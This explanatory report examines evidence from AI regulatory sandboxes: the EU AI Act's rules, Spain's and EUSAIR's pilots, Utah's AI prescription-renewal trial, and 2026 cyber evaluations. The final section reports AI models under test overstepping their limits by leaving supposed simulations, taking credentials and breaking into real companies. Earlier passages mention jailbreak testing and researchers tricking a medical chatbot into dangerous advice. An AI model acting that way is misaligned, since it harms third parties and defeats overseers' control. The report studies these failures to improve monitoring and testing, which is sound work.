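At the end of the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. The provider can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed successfully. The provider can use both documents in its conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Market inspectors and certification bodies must take them "positively into account" and use them to speed up the assessment to a reasonable extent.

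That gives the report some legal weight, but Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, stresses that leaving a sandbox brings no presumption of conformity. A provider can get that presumption by following a harmonised standard. Article 57 also sets no minimum content for the tests, so an exit report on the hiring agent could describe three months of legal advice or an error rate measured on 2,000 applications.

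Most outsiders won't be able to read the report, because the authority can publish it only if the provider explicitly agrees. Even the Commission needs the provider's agreement to see it. The public gets the authority's annual report on the sandbox, which has to cover incidents and lessons learned, or an abstract of it.

A participant that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is protected from administrative fines under the Act. The protection extends to other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for them actively took part in the supervision and gave guidance. The provider stays liable for harm to others. If Alba lost a job because of the trial, she could still claim damages under the applicable liability law, even though the regulator had approved the plan.

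Researchers disagree on whether a sandbox can relax the rules. Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, write that authorities may grant temporary exemptions under certain conditions, for example from documentation or logging duties. Ahern lists the inability to relax rules among the scheme's weaknesses. The amended Article 57 supports her reading. It requires authorities to use their discretion in favour of innovation, but only within the limits of the law, and gives them no power to waive a requirement. An exemption from logging would also remove much of the evidence a trial is supposed to produce.

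### The implementing act and the Union-level sandbox

Article 57 leaves many practical details to an implementing act, a set of binding rules that the European Commission adopts under a law. Article 58 lists what the act must cover: who may take part, how applications, monitoring and exit work, and what terms participants accept.

The Commission published a draft of the implementing regulation in December 2025 and has now adopted the final version. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), an entry in a Norwegian database of EU law, dates the regulation to 10 November 2026 and its publication to the next day. Countries therefore had less than nine months until their deadline. According to newmoney's *ΕΕ*, a Greek press report, applicants must show that their system is not yet on the market or has changed enough to need a new assessment. Small firms and start-ups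 get priority and don't pay for the support.

The eligibility rule matters for systems that change often. The hiring agent's provider might be able to return to the sandbox if it replaced the underlying language model after launch and the authority agreed that the change was substantial.

The 2026 amendment also allows, but does not require, the AI Office to run a sandbox for the whole Union. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Its sandbox would cover the systems it supervises, mainly those built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model. Many of the best-known AI agents fit that description.

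### Spain's twelve systems

In November 2023, before the EU had finished the Act, Spain issued a royal decree creating a trial scheme based on the draft law. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, Marcelin's briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the sandbox opened in 2025 and began hosting 12 high-risk systems. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, then used the experience to write guidelines, which it published in December 2025.

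The decree provided for a competitive selection, with criteria that included how innovative a system was, how much it could affect society or business, how transparent its algorithm was and how close it was to launch. The organizers also wanted a mix of high-risk uses. These are sensible ways to choose firms a regulator can learn from, but they favour developers who are well prepared and willing to be examined. Even if all 12 systems had performed perfectly, nobody could infer much about the average high-risk system in Spain.

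Under the decree, participants assessed their own systems against the draft Act's requirements, which included automatic logging, and the authorities advised them. This process tests whether a firm can produce the right documents and controls. An authority can learn, for instance, that small companies find the logging requirement confusing without measuring how often a system makes wrong decisions.

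AESIA's guidelines cover subjects such as risk management, human oversight, logs and serious incidents. They aren't binding, but they came out two years before the duties will apply, and the hiring agent's provider could use them to design its log. Marcelin's account contains no test results for any of the 12 systems, and it doesn't identify any that acted without a person's approval or that the firms tested on real users. The Spanish pilot is evidence that a regulator can turn work with a dozen firms into practical advice. To provide evidence about autonomous systems, Spain would need to publish how many actions at least one of them took alone, how many it corrected, and how many of those corrections a reviewer would have made.

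### A technical test in the EUSAIR pilot

EUSAIR, an EU-funded project that coordinates sandbox pilots ahead of the deadline, went further into testing. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) describes one pilot, in which the researchers tried out software for collecting and reporting test results. An Italian start-up brought an assistant, based on a language model, that helps a person write a data protection impact assessment through a conversation in English, French or Italian. EU law requires this document before some risky uses of personal data.

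The testers ran two tests. One used StrongReject, a public collection of prompts meant to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. The other, written for this pilot, measured how well different models completed the assessment in the three languages. In the first run, a "non-trivial proportion" of the StrongReject attacks succeeded. The start-up added safeguards, and a second run showed improvement. The official exit report includes the results in an appendix.

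The start-up fixed a real weakness before launch, which is the purpose of a sandbox. The size of the improvement is unknown because the paper gives no percentages. The second run used the same benchmark as the first, so the safeguards may work less well against attacks the developers hadn't seen. The assistant drafts a document for a person to use, so its results are weak evidence about software that acts and corrects its own faults.

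The audit trail was the weakest part of the pilot. Buscemi and colleagues argue that a regulator must be able to verify that nobody altered the results between the test and the report, and their software includes a tamper-evident log for two of its components. But the pilot generated no audit logs, and the testers ran both tests outside the software and imported the results. A reader of the exit report therefore has to trust that the testers imported the results they obtained. The researchers acknowledge this and present the pilot as evidence only for the parts of the software they used.

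Even with better logs, someone would still have had to decide what to test. In the cases the software is designed for, a technical tester chooses the tests in consultation with the provider, and the authority can insist on a minimum set. A provider that influences the choice could make its product look good by leaving out a test the product would fail. The software is designed to record which tests were chosen and print the list in the report, so an inspector can see that nobody tested the hiring agent on siblings, but she still has to realize that siblings matter. The pilot's technical, legal and subject experts also interpreted the same results differently.

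### What regulators and small firms gain

Supporters of sandboxes expect regulators to learn how a new technology works before they have to enforce rules on it, and small firms to get advice they couldn't otherwise afford. Spain's guidelines are some evidence for the first claim, and the Italian start-up's repair is some for the second. Both are single examples reported by the organizers or people close to them. Ahern notes how little empirical research exists on whether sandboxes work. The better studies, like those of the FCA's scheme, mostly measure investment.

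The benefits may also reach few companies. Ahern cites World Bank findings that sandboxes take a lot of staff time to help a small number of participants, while advice centres can answer far more firms, and sooner. Spain's sandbox, with twelve systems, fits that pattern. But in a sandbox the regulator sees an actual product, and if it publishes what it learns, as Spain did, other firms can benefit too. Those firms would see test results as well as general advice only if participants agreed to publish their exit reports.

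### Capacity, uneven practice and weak incentives

A regulator needs engineers as well as lawyers to supervise the testing of an autonomous agent. In their 2025 paper, Buscemi and colleagues distinguish sandboxes that offer legal guidance from those that add technical tests, and point out that authorities must hire or bring in technical experts for the second kind. EUSAIR's pilot relied on testers from a research institute in Luxembourg. Article 57 requires countries to provide "sufficient resources", which is a vague standard.

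The slow start suggests that many countries lack that capacity. According to Marcelin, Ahern found in August 2025 that only Spain had a working sandbox, five countries were setting one up, four had announced plans and 16 had not communicated any. (The figures add up to 26 of the 27 member states.) That was a year before the original deadline, which the EU then moved. A country could meet the new deadline with only a legal helpdesk, because Article 57 permits but does not require testing in real-world conditions.

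Ahern also worries that national sandboxes will interpret the same rules differently and that firms will choose the most lenient one. So few sandboxes are open that there has been little chance to observe this. The new implementing regulation should reduce the differences in procedure, but two authorities could still disagree about whether the sisters' case reveals a serious fault. The EU is also trying to coordinate sandboxes outside AI. In September the Commission proposed a non-binding recommendation, which Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees as a possible basis for a shared innovation culture. Member states have since agreed to it, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*. It encourages joint guidance on how to evaluate sandboxes, which would help with the shortage of research if countries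 acted on it.

Participation is voluntary, and Ahern identifies three reasons a firm might not apply: it has to reveal confidential details to a regulator, gets no relief from the rules, and leaves without a presumption of conformity. The FCA, by contrast, could offer a restricted licence or waive some of its own rules. A regulator's advice is more useful while standards are missing, but it will become less so once firms can follow a finished standard instead. The protection from fines also matters less before December 2027, because most of the duties a hiring agent could breach don't apply until then. A provider confident in its monitor still has a reason to apply, because a good exit report may speed up its conformity assessment, but one that suspects its monitor discards siblings can test it privately and show the authorities nothing until the law requires it.

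## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals: a regulatory sandbox with real patients

Utah has published some test results from its sandbox, whereas Spain published advice but no results. In Utah's trial, an AI system made by Doctronic helps decide whether to renew real patients' prescriptions, under the supervision of the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Physicians have been reviewing the system's decisions, so the record can be compared with their judgments.

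### How a renewal works

Suppose a man in rural Utah has taken lisinopril for high blood pressure for six years and has no refills left. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is titled a draft although the parties signed it in October 2025, sets out how he can renew the prescription. He opens an account, proves his identity and photographs the pill bottle. Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed medicines. The AI then asks him whether the drug is working and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.

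If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI recommends another 30, 60 or 90 days of the same drug at the same dose. It escalates the case to a physician if the answers conflict, the case is too complex, or Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician. Each renewal costs the patient $4, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

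The agreement listed 192 drugs, from vitamin D and ibuprofen to antidepressants, birth-control pills and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, and the AI may not start a new treatment or change a dose.

### The rules Utah relaxed and the reports it gets back

Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to authorize prescription renewals. Under the agreement, the state's licensing division won't penalize Doctronic for letting its AI authorize them. It also won't discipline clinicians merely for being the named prescriber on renewals for patients they never dealt with. Patients can still sue if they are injured.

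One exemption in the agreement excuses the AI from Utah's requirement that telehealth providers create and keep a medical record for each patient and make it available to the patient. Doctronic promised to log every decision point in the system and keep the log open to review, but the log belongs to the company, and the agreement gives patients no right to it.

Each month Doctronic reports how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of those a physician reviewed, and how often the two agreed. It also reports complaints, known harms, and de-identified excerpts from a random sample of cases. The agreement calls for checks on the integrity of software and data, but it doesn't require a checkpoint outside the company or a second party to write the records.

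Pharmacies could provide a second record of approved renewals, because each one reaches a pharmacist with a label that identifies it as AI-generated. An auditor could match those prescriptions against Doctronic's log. But pharmacies would have no record of requests that the AI escalated and no physician renewed, so the auditor would still have to rely on Doctronic's log for denials.

### Still in phase one

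The original agreement set out three phases, with less review in each.

| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every AI renewal decision, before the pharmacy receives the prescription |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every AI renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state has since tightened the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. Under the old rule, the first 250 patients could all have been taking blood-pressure pills, and the AI would then have moved on to blood thinners with no track record on them.

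The agreement lists measures that Doctronic must track, such as the rate of agreement with physicians, but sets no thresholds for them. The office's FAQ says that review normally becomes lighter once the agreement rate reaches a specified number. Without a published number for Doctronic, an outsider can't tell whether 91% agreement would be enough.

Early coverage made the pilot sound more autonomous than it was. Becker's Hospital Review reported in January that the AI renewed prescriptions "without physician involvement", although the same article mentioned that physicians were checking the first cases. Seven months in, the pilot was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, describes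 a physician approving every recommended renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. The results below therefore concern an AI that recommends renewals, and nobody has yet observed how its renewals turn out without a physician's approval.

The agreement's first term ended in October 2026. The office must approve any extension and can grant up to two, each lasting a year.

### The first five months

The state published its first results in May. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give the number of cases, which determines how precise the agreement rate is. If physicians had reviewed 100 recommended renewals, a 91% agreement rate would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 84% to 95%, compared with 89% to 93% if they had reviewed 1,000.

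TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the percentages, which the table converts into cases per 100 requests.

| The AI's decision | The physician's view | Cases per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Renewal was appropriate | 65.5 |
| Renew | Wanted more information, such as a laboratory result | 6.5 |
| Escalate | Escalation was appropriate | 19.3 |
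| Escalate | Escalation was overly cautious | 8.7 |

The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician disagreed, a second physician reviewed the case and usually agreed with the AI. In 97% of recommended renewals, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate.

The way the 97% was calculated favors the AI, because only cases in which the first physician objected went to a second. A second opinion could therefore raise the AI's score but never lower it. If two physicians each objected to a random 9% of renewals, both would object to the same one less than 1% of the time, and the AI would score over 99% regardless of how well it had performed. Here the second physician also objected in about a third of the contested cases, so those objections were probably not random, and the roughly two cases per 100 requests in which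 both physicians wanted more information deserve the closest review.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the trial, states that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic also rated the risk in each disagreement itself, using a published medical scale, and none of the reported cases went above "minor-to-moderate".

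In March, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, criticized the pilot for having no plans for independent evaluation. The state has since started one. Its slides for the licensing board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, list third-party validation of the reported data among the improvements. Fierce Healthcare mentions that the review is under way but gives no findings. A review that only validated the data would show whether Doctronic's physicians agreed 91% of the time, as reported, but not whether they were right to agree.

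### The 99.2% figure belongs to another task

Doctronic's application to the state cited a different result, from 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Press reports on the renewals repeated the number, but it came from patients with new complaints who needed a diagnosis. Whether to renew a patient's lisinopril, by contrast, depends on their kidney function, their potassium level and what has happened to them since their last appointment.

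Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. In the same 500 cases, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's only 81% of the time, so in at least 18% of cases the treatments matched even though the diagnoses differed. This can be harmless, since a doctor may recommend rest and fluids for several illnesses, but it suggests that "matching treatment" was an easy standard to meet.

### What agreement with a physician can show

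An agreement rate doesn't show whether the AI or the physician was right. Suppose each makes the correct yes-or-no decision 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree in 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of cases, close to the pilot's 91%. The pilot's rate could also come from one of them being perfect and the other being right 91% of the time. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, both could be wrong more often than these figures imply.

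The AI and the physicians are likely to share mistakes in this pilot because the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose the man on lisinopril has lost kidney function since spring and doesn't know it. The AI asks about recent illness, he answers no, and the physician reads his answer. Both approve the renewal because neither has the blood test that would show the problem, much as a replayed policy decision repeats an error in the order database. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), its chair, Alan Smith, warned at the May meeting that patients may omit medical history, intentionally or not.

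The physicians presumably also knew what the AI had recommended. A reviewer can agree and move to the next case, but has to justify the extra work of disagreeing.

Counting both renewals and escalations, the AI and the physicians agreed in about 85 of 100 requests. A program that renewed everything would have matched the physicians in about 74, assuming they would have renewed wherever they called the escalation overly cautious. The AI did better because it held back cases that physicians also wanted to hold back. This is evidence of skill, though less impressive than the 91% figure suggests.

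The average also counts every disagreement equally. An unnecessary escalation delays a renewal and sometimes leaves a gap in treatment, while a mistaken renewal of a blood thinner could kill the patient. The state says in its slides that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That would be a fair standard for a task on which competent doctors differ, but the published percentages don't show how the state made the comparison. They include a second physician's review only for contested cases, in which the two physicians usually disagreed.

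In a letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians argued that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe for independent use. Physicians whom Doctronic doesn't pay could provide better evidence by doing a blind review of a random sample of the tool's decisions, as with content moderation. They would need to see each patient's full health record and interview some of the patients. Their review would only assess the decisions, so someone would also have to follow the patients to find out whether any were harmed.

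Routine requests reveal little about how the system handles patients who try to deceive it. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that security researchers had tricked Doctronic's technology into tripling a dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment. They used the company's public chatbot, and the pilot has some separate safeguards. The state office concluded that hard stops prevented the AI from dispensing controlled drugs and that those safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, but the researchers had imitated users who try to deceive the system, not typical ones.

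### How much 250 clean cases prove

Suppose a group of medicines reaches 250 renewals and the reviewers find no serious error. As with the shop's 300 clean refunds, the true error rate could still be above zero. If each renewal has a probability p of a serious error, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

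(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this bound the rule of three. For 250 cases, the bound is 3/250, or 1.2%.

| Cases without a serious error | Highest rate still plausible | Errors that rate would cause in 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
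| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The second row combines the first two phases of the original agreement. The true rate may be far lower than the upper bound. But to be confident that serious errors affect fewer than one renewal in 10,000, Utah would need about 30,000 renewals without a serious error. A single serious error among 250 would raise the bound to about 1.9%.

The new rule counts prescriptions, whereas the original counted patients. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many users come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If a patient with three renewals forgets to mention kidney disease, all three have the same flaw, so 250 prescriptions may carry less information than 250 patients would.

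A single drug can also dominate a group. The agreement's drug list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban and rivaroxaban, two stronger blood thinners. If the state uses those classes as its groups and 230 of the 250 prescriptions are for aspirin, the whole class could advance with only 20 prescriptions for the other drugs. Twenty cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of about 14% (the 3/n shortcut gives 15%, which is slightly too high for such a small sample).

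The system may also change. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found many escalations overly cautious. The state office welcomes overcaution in a new system and has said it isn't rushing to reduce it. If Doctronic does make the change, the earlier clean cases will come from a more cautious version than the one in use. Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted by TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an approved tool without the scrutiny it first received.

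Phase three would find rare errors slowly. If ten of 10,000 monthly renewals were seriously wrong, a 5% sample would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about a 65% chance. Reviewers could improve those chances by checking more renewals for blood thinners and fewer for vitamins, but they would need to know in advance where errors are likely.

### Harms that appear after the trial

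Like the human advisers in the FCA's trials, the physicians in phase one protect patients, but their involvement means that this phase doesn't show how patients would fare if the AI renewed prescriptions alone.

Later phases could measure harm, but some harm takes months to develop. If a drug no longer suits a patient, he may take it for half a year before a blood test reveals the damage. Doctronic's final report is due 30 days after the agreement ends, when a patient who got a 90-day renewal on the last day would still have 60 days of tablets left.

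Doctronic must report the adverse outcomes it becomes aware of, but a patient who collapses will probably go to a hospital where the staff don't know about the pilot. If a monthly report lists no adverse outcomes, it could be because no one was hurt or because no one told Doctronic. The state could check by matching the pilot's patients with hospital and pharmacy records for a set period, such as a year, after their last renewal.

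Failing to renew a prescription is also dangerous. In its May memorandum on health records, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) cites an estimate that Americans' failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year. If the AI saves the man in rural Utah from two weeks without blood-pressure pills, that is a benefit that agreement rates don't measure. The office acknowledged at three months that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

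The memorandum also mentions an unknown self-selection bias, because people who choose an AI renewal may differ from those who wait for a doctor. Once the state is satisfied that the system is safe, it could offer early access to a randomly chosen half of eligible applicants while the rest renew as usual, then compare missed doses and hospital visits in the two groups.

### The licensing board asks for a halt

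The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office on 20 April and strongly recommended that it suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. Its members argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor reassesses the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works. Without that reassessment, patients may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

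The state declined the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician was approving every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They also noted that the board's role is advisory and that only 11 of its 14 members had signed the letter, outside a public meeting.

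The state's answer is persuasive about patients in phase one, when a physician approved each renewal, but the board objected mainly to the pilot's purpose. The limits on drugs and the automatic escalation of doubtful cases would remain in all three phases. However, the state refused to suspend the pilot on the grounds that a physician was reviewing every renewal, and that review is designed to weaken in phases two and three, so the safety of phase one can't justify the later phases by itself. The board unanimously ratified its letter at a public meeting on 21 May, which resolved the procedural complaint.

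### Whether the AI needs the patient's health record

Critics had noticed that the AI isn't required to check a patient's medical record. Surescripts data can show that a patient collected lisinopril in June, but not that his kidney tests worsened in August or that a cardiologist told him to stop. In its memorandum of 6 May, the office accepts that a full record would support a better-informed decision, and that the missing information matters most in long-term care, which is what the pilot covers.

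The memorandum lists three options. Under the first, the AI could renew a prescription only if it obtained the record or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment. Under the second, Doctronic would recommend one of these steps and note the reason if the patient declined. The third was to change nothing. The office chose the second because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict requirement could exclude the people who would benefit most. It also noted that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny. A covering doctor may clear a queue of requests, and Utah's pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill from their own records.

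The comparison with ordinary practice is fair, because holding the AI to a higher standard than a hurried doctor would need a reason. But one of the memorandum's main arguments is weak. It plays down the benefit of requiring records, arguing that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. A few pages later, it proposes laboratory checks for four drugs on that list. Patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel would need current laboratory values on file before later renewals, and patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

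The same document criticized Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In January, Becker's Hospital Review had reported that Doctronic held malpractice insurance that made its AI as accountable as a physician. The office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot.

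### Changes after the protest

The state removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. It also set up a working group with the board. Outside clinical and technical reviewers will assess new applicants.

The next pilot began on 5 October, when a company called Nolla Health started offering AI prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels, including first prescriptions. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), Nolla met the board before it got approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews, which removes one weakness of the Doctronic results. Nolla's first phase has only 100 patients, so the true error rate could be about 3% even if the reviews found no errors, but a bad outcome is usually only a rash.

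### An experiment or an exemption

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supported the board's call for a suspension. A wider criticism of regulatory sandboxes is that they are mainly exemptions, which companies receive on the first day whether or not the public later gets useful evidence.

Utah's office defends the arrangement as a way to learn. Its FAQ argues that many of the state's rules predate the technology, so a rule can block a useful product for reasons unrelated to the harm it was meant to prevent. A supervised trial lets lawmakers find out whether that is happening before they rewrite the rule for everyone. The office can end the agreement at any time, and the agency that regulates the profession has to sign it. In its launch announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), the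 state promised to publish its findings. It has since published some that would probably have stayed secret in a private trial.

The exemption has done little so far because a physician still approves every renewal, so the AI's work resembles that of an assistant who prepares the paperwork. It starts to matter in phase two, when a prescription can be sent without anyone having read it, and the state can still refuse to start that phase. Whether the pilot deserves to be called an experiment will depend on how the state makes that decision. Outsiders can check the office's reasoning if it publishes the number of cases, a pass mark and the independent review before it decides. A decision based only on Doctronic's monthly reports would make the pilot look much more like an exemption from the rules.

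According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, although federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would make such relief more formal by letting AI companies apply through the White House's science and technology office for waivers from federal rules. A waiver would last two years, and renewals could extend it to ten. Applicants would have to describe the risks to health, safety and consumers, and how they planned to reduce them.

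Cruz and other supporters argue that outdated rules hold American companies back in competition with China. They say it is better to waive a specific rule for a specific product, and require reporting, than to make firms wait for years or repeal the rule without knowing the effects. Congress could also learn from waivers which rules no longer serve a purpose. Public Citizen opposed the bill, arguing that it would turn the public into test subjects.

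The supporters' case for waiving a rule is strongest when the rule is outdated, such as a requirement for a paper form. It is weaker when the rule is itself the safeguard, as with a physician's signature, because waiving it exposes people to the harm that the trial is supposed to measure. The length of the waiver also matters, because a company with a ten-year federal waiver could build its whole business on it, making it much harder for a regulator to end the trial, whatever the results. Utah's law allows at most three years, including extensions.

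## Security tests that reached real companies in 2026: what a test environment can show

Firms that test how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks may run thousands of tests within two or three days, so they can't easily have a person review each one, as a physician in Utah does with each prescription renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. They rely on the test environment to keep the models away from real targets. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that models under test had broken into real organizations. All three had used environments from Irregular, an outside firm that assesses the security risks of new models.

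### A boundary that existed only in the instructions

In each test, a model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from another machine. Anthropic's prompt told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, and set no limits on where it could search. But the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular.

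Anthropic began looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations that day, and had found three incidents by the next day. The review covered 141,006 runs, six of which had led to a break-in. The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for at least twelve weeks. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything either.

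In the most serious incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the simulated target, found the real company, took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's live data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package to a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an internal research model searched for alternatives to a target it couldn't reach and broke into an unrelated company.

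Google's case began similarly. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that the simulated organization shared its name with a real one, and that a supposedly isolated system was still connected to the internet. Gemini entered three companies' systems in May using guessed or publicly exposed login details. Irregular told Google about the breaches in late July. Google confirmed them in September after questions from *The Wall Street Journal*, as Sabin (2026) also reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

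Meta disclosed its case on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Its Muse Spark 1.1 model exploited a weakness in another company's service. CTech reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said it learned of the incident only when Irregular contacted it. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* quotes an unnamed source as saying that the model also changed the victim's internal systems.

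| Company | Boundary the testers assumed | What was wrong | Time before the company knew | How the company found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A simulation with no internet | Live internet access, and one invented name that belonged to a real site | April to late July | Its own review of the models' transcripts |
| Google | An isolated system | Live internet access, and an invented name that belonged to a real company | May to late July | Notice from Irregular |
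| Meta | A closed test environment | Live internet access | Unclear | Notice from Irregular |

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the name clash to human error. Its engineers normally check that an invented name is free, but they missed a little-known domain. Irregular also says that the problem came from a single scenario and that the companies' disclosures are "not materially separate incidents". The single-scenario claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three incidents had a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared cause doesn't make several incidents one.

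The disagreement affects which remedy to choose. A better check on names might have prevented Anthropic's most serious incident, but the other two didn't depend on a name clash. All three incidents involved the open connection.

### Why the logs raised no alarm

Anthropic had the transcripts of its six runs all along, but it lacked a way to pick them out of the other 141,000. Irregular points out that an attack exercise fills its logs with suspicious activity, so an ordinary security monitor flags much of what the model is supposed to do. The breaches occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

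Suppose a firm runs 100,000 simulations and ten of them reach a real company. A monitor that catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about 1,010 alerts, about 1,000 of them false. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each alert would need more than four weeks of full-time work.

A record of network connections avoids most of this problem if the test is meant to be sealed. Any connection to an outside address is then a fault, whatever the model was trying to do, so the monitor doesn't have to distinguish a permitted attack from a forbidden one. The network equipment can also keep a second record that doesn't rely on the model or the software running it to report the connection. Anthropic accepts that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Outside experts quoted in Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* thought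 monitoring could have revealed the connection in time to stop the experiment.

An even simpler check is to try opening an outside website from the test machine before the model starts. Apparently nobody tested whether the boundary described in the prompt existed. Anthropic's list of measures that could have helped includes checking every route to the internet beforehand.

### What a test result applies to

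A test result holds for the version of the model that took the test, with the tools and permissions it had, on the tasks it attempted and in those surroundings. To apply the weakest-link rule in their framework, Singh and colleagues grade each kind of evidence as absent, weak, moderate or strong. A claim about deployment gets the lowest grade among the kinds it needs:

L(D) = min e(d)

D is the claim, d runs over every kind of evidence without which the claim would fail, and e(d) is the grade of each.

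One of their worked examples, about agents that use software tools, closely fits the refund shop. Suppose the shop's agent handles 95% of complaints correctly on a copy of the order database. The testers kept complete records and anyone can rerun the tests, so the evidence is strong on those two counts. But nobody has tested whether the permission limits hold on the real payment account. That evidence is absent, so the claim "the agent is safe to use on real accounts" is graded absent too. The shop can still make the narrower claim that the agent completes these tasks with these tools on the copy.

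The grades are judgments, and the minimum isn't a probability of safety. The rule is mainly useful for choosing the next test. For the shop, that would be a test of the permission limits with a small amount of real money.

The same reasoning applies to the cyber evaluations.

| Test result | What it supports | What someone must still show |
|---|---|---|
| A model completes a simulated attack with its safeguards off | This version can do this task with these tools | Whether the safeguards on the released version would block it |
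| A model never leaves a sealed network | The network held during these runs | Whether the model would stay within its permissions if it could leave |
| A model stops in one run after finding that its target is real | It can stop in that situation | How often it stops, on other tasks and in later versions |

The last column of the first row matters for Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic ran its evaluations without classifiers, the programs that detect and block misuse in its public products, to measure what the underlying model could do. Anthropic states that those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. That may well be true, but it is a claim about the model and the safeguards together. The framework credits a safeguard only on evidence specific to it, such as a record of it stopping deliberate violations quickly enough. Even a perfect safeguard on the public product would not have protected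 the companies that the test version attacked.

The network alone could explain a clean record in the second row. To measure restraint, testers have to give the model a chance to exceed its permissions and make sure that doing so harms nobody.

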